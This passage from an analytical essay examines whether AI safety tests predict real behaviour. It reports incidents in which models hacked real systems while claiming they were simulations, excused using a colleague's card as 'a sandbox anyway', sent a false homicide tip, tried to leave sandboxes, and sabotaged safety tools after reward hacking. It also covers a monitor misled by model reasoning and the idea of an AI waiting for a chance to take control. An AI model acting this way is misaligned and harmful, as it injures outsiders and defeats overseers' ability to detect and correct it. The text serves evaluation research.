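Anthropic at first largely accepted this explanation. Its researchers then edited the evidence shown to the model at points in the record and restarted it from there. Clearer signs that the network was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, which saw each piece of evidence without the preceding history, were much more likely to read it as coming from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted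 the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

A model's statement that "this is a simulation" is therefore weak evidence of what controls its behaviour. The statement may be an honest mistake or an excuse, and the experiments suggest that for Mythos 5 it was at least partly an excuse.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake when it found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target and attacked that company's website. When researchers later went back to points in the attack and questioned the model, 89 percent of the time it said the company was real, and 75 percent of the time it said it had permission. The researchers also restarted it with various pieces of evidence added.

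| Evidence added | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned the site or tried to bypass a login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| Registration record of a years-old business | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| Notice on the site that access is not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| Instruction from the user that access is prohibited | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The registration record made almost no difference, which makes sense because the model already accepted that the company was real. Its behaviour depended on whether it thought it had permission. A tester who checked only whether Opus 4.7 could tell a real target from an invented one would have found that it could, and might have wrongly expected it to leave the real one alone.

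A third model, which Anthropic uses only for research, spent a long time checking whether the internet it could reach was real and concluded that this was a replica of the entire internet. It later realised its mistake and stopped. But when researchers restarted it at that point, it stopped in only about 5 or 6 percent of reruns, so it probably stopped in the original run by luck.

### Tests on the open internet

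Testers can make a test realistic by deliberately using the real internet. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, did this when it gave Mythos 5 a similar hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

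Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that agents in the institute's tests invented false identities online and, in some cases, tried to slip harmful code into open-source software. The institute's researchers were not yet sure when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. Using a real environment therefore doesn't guarantee that the model treats it as real.

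On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed further model actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four types: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, getting around a restriction on data that required a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a web tool. The company found minimal real-world impact and considered these actions much less severe than the earlier hacking incidents.

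Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's task, which was to invent and perform "example tasks on randomly selected webpages". Claude Haiku 4.5 landed on a page about an unsolved murder and used a police department's form to report that it had seen someone matching the description nearby, although the page contained no description. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam.

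This case could have a simpler explanation than a mistaken belief about reality. The assignment called for example tasks, and filling in a form is an obvious one. A simulated website might have produced the same behaviour without involving the police.

Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This makes the tests safer, but the company now has to imitate more of the internet, which may give models more signs that they are in a test.

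### The incidents rebuilt in simulation

Anthropic also rebuilt parts of the incidents in simulation to compare its models. Another AI system, the auditor, wrote the responses from the websites and people the model dealt with. In one scenario, the model could reach the flag only by going outside the permitted network. In another, it could finish an ordinary programming or data task only by probing or breaking the boundary of its *sandbox*, the closed-off part of a computer it was supposed to stay in.

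| Model | Severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

In every run with a severely harmful act, the model treated the situation as fake in some way. In 76 percent of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it wrote as though the whole environment was simulated. In the other 24 percent, it accepted that the computers were real but explained away the people as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did serious harm only after stating that they were in a simulation.

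In these tests, unlike in the original incidents, the models were right that they were being tested. Their belief seems to have made harm more likely, whereas Opus 4 was less likely to blackmail when it thought it was in a test. Recognition can therefore make the measured rate of misbehaviour too low or too high, and a tester can't correct for it without knowing which.

Suppose a model causes harm in half of the runs it believes are simulated and in none of the others. If it believes this of 60 percent of simulated runs and 2 percent of real ones, it will cause harm in 30 percent of simulated runs and 1 percent of real ones. But it might mistake real use for a simulation far more often when there are misleading signs, such as a prompt that wrongly states that the model has no internet access. The developer needs to measure the rate of this mistake separately, in the kinds of setting where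 the model will work.

Anthropic is cautious about the rates for other reasons too. The auditor tries to draw out bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment. Nobody knows how often real work combines an impossible task with unclear permissions. The comparison between models is more informative than the rates, because Mythos 5 did much worse than the two newer models in both scenarios. However, Anthropic doesn't trust the tests to rank all its models exactly.

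Anthropic's tests before the release of Mythos 5 had not predicted misconduct this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation. This was a false clearance like that of the smart-home lamps, whose simulator left out a delay that mattered.

The model's training may have contributed, because many training environments are simulations and a model that is unsure may lean towards concluding that it is in one. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that a website or application was fake. In one episode, it used a colleague's credit card without clear permission and gave the excuse that it was in "a sandbox anyway". These excuses became less common during training, which suggests that the training did not consistently reward them.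 Anthropic found no single cause.

### How well such studies predict real use

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to AI systems escaping their developers' control, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy themselves. Three of the researchers independently rated each study on whether it measured the intended property, whether it covered the property's full scope, and whether the result would hold in real use. They settled disagreements by majority vote. If a study got the lowest rating on any of these criteria, they classed its evidence as speculative.

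None of the 19 studies had high external validity. Uuk and colleagues rated six of the eight properties "weakly plausible", including strategic deception, for which they had the most evidence. This label describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The ratings were low mostly because the set-ups were artificial, not because tests looked for a property and failed to find it.

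The researchers rated one property, situational awareness, "weakly implausible". It includes a model's knowledge of itself and its ability to work out what situation it is in, which it would need to recognise a test. The study with the strongest methods found evidence against it, although the rating was very sensitive to how strictly the researchers scored the studies. The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, and the later results for GPT-5.2 are good evidence that newer models can recognise many tests. However, a model may recognise a test from the format of the prompt while knowing little about itself.

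Uuk and colleagues suspect that weak external validity leads to underestimates of risk. Mythos 5's behaviour on the real internet supports this view, since it was worse than earlier tests had suggested. But an artificial test can also exaggerate a risk by giving the model no acceptable option. The review's sample probably leans towards exaggeration, because the researchers chose studies partly for their influence, and studies with striking results attract more attention.

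### Models trained to have a flaw

Researchers can also deliberately train a model to deceive, cheat or pursue a hidden goal, and then study how the flaw appears in its behaviour and whether their methods can detect or remove it. They call such models *model organisms*, after the mice and flies that biologists study.

The flawed model's similarity to an ordinary one is partly concrete. Both are neural networks, sometimes built from the same original, and researchers can study the flawed one without knowing how it stores what it has learned. But the flawed model acquired its flaw differently from how an ordinary model would. A model that has copied a thousand written examples of lying might lie in a narrow, fixed way that a little further training removes. One that came to lie because lying earned it higher scores might lie more flexibly. To meet Roush's condition for learning from a sample,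 researchers therefore need a reason to think the two models belong to the same kind despite their different histories.

Some model organisms acquire their flaws more naturally. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an experimental Anthropic model, reported in November 2025, that researchers trained on real coding environments used to develop Claude. It began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do this. The misconduct grew out of *reward hacking* (getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task). However, the researchers had first taught the model ways to cheat, so its training still differed from an ordinary model's.

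A test from September 2026 allows a direct comparison. Anthropic simulated parts of a real attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and gave the model a hacking exercise it could not solve honestly. To reach the flag, the model had to break into an internal system, upload a malicious dataset to the imitation Hugging Face, and use a leaked password-like token to read private data. The researchers made each step technically easy so that the result would depend on the model's willingness, not its skill.

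A version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to be more willing to hack rewards attacked the imitation Hugging Face in 38 percent of runs. None of the eight production models did so, including the ordinary Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, which was reckless in the other scenarios. The comparison supports the claim that training in reward hacking can make a model more willing to attack outsiders, but the specially trained model's behaviour was a poor guide to that of the production models. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking explains much of the difference between its models in the sandbox test, but hasn't confirmed this.

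A remedy that works in staged tests may carry over to real use better than the rate of misbehaviour measured in them. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its training and trained it with more environments that reward a model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocks its task. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, this copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The production model had acquired this same flaw, so there is little doubt that the experiment studied the right kind of flaw. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 scored below 2, and Anthropic thinks that such training may account for some of the improvement. Their training also changed in many other ways, so their scores are weaker evidence than the comparison between the two versions of Mythos 5.

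### The condition that no safe test can include

Even if models never noticed an artificial prompt or an implausible email, tests would still not show how a model behaves when it is likely to succeed in taking control of its own operation. Suppose an AI has aims that conflict with its developers' and could achieve them by taking such control. If it tries too early and fails, the developers will retrain it or shut it down, so it has a reason to behave well until it is likely to succeed.

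The condition that matters most is then a real opportunity to succeed, but nobody can safely offer one, because an AI that took it would no longer be under control. Testers can offer a fake opportunity, but an AI able to take control of real systems would probably also be good at telling that it was fake. We would therefore expect good behaviour in every safe test both from a trustworthy AI and from one waiting for a real opportunity.

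Uuk and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the most dangerous properties, writing that high external validity for these "may be structurally unachievable" in responsible research. That would limit the evidence anyone can gather, but it would not show that the danger is absent.

The argument seems sound in showing that passing tests can't rule out such aims if the AI plans well enough. It doesn't show that any AI has them, and in the incidents of 2026, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempts to evade oversight.

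One reply is that AI systems and their opportunities change gradually, so a system that is only fairly good at judging its chances should sometimes act too early. Developers would then see clumsy attempts before competent ones. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model is waiting for an opportunity to misbehave. If a waiting model would reveal this in 20 percent of tests, five independent tests with clean results lower the estimate to 3.5 percent. If it would never reveal this, the estimate stays at 10 percent however many tests the model passes.

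The reply also suggests testing in stages that gradually increase exposure to possible harm, as *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends. The paper is concerned mainly with unreliable agents, which suit this method well because they have no reason to hide their errors. A deceptive agent's results might improve as it learned to recognise opportunities for misbehaviour that could not succeed. Extrapolation can also fail when a new process takes over, as it did when the C-141's shock wave moved at Mach 0.85 after good agreement between wind tunnel and flight at Mach 0.75.

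Gradual change helps most if developers also monitor the model in real use, much as Ofria finally tracked his organisms in their main environment. Ofria could remove an organism before it spread, but Uuk and colleagues warn that in the most severe cases people might be unable to detect a loss of control or recover from it, so monitoring might come too late.

Another reply is to test the methods of control instead of the AI's intentions. Researchers can try a method on a similar problem whose answer they know, such as finding a flaw that colleagues planted in a model, or spotting an attack in the record of a past incident. Anthropic used past incidents to test one of its monitoring systems, in which an AI model reads records of other models' work and flags dangerous actions.

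The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. But it caught the internal research model's incident only because that model's reasoning identified the harm, and without the reasoning it flagged nothing. Neither setting was reliable by itself, and the researchers learned this without giving a dangerous AI a real opportunity to misbehave.

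Such trials can expose a bad method, but a method that passes them may still fail on a much more capable AI. A model doesn't hide a planted flaw unless someone trains it to, and then it can hide the flaw only as well as its abilities allow. Developers therefore have more reason to trust a method that doesn't depend on what the AI believes or says. Cutting off the AI's internet access is one example, and Anthropic thinks the four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Engineers can check such a barrier without knowing the AI's aims, though a more capable AI might find a weakness they had missed.
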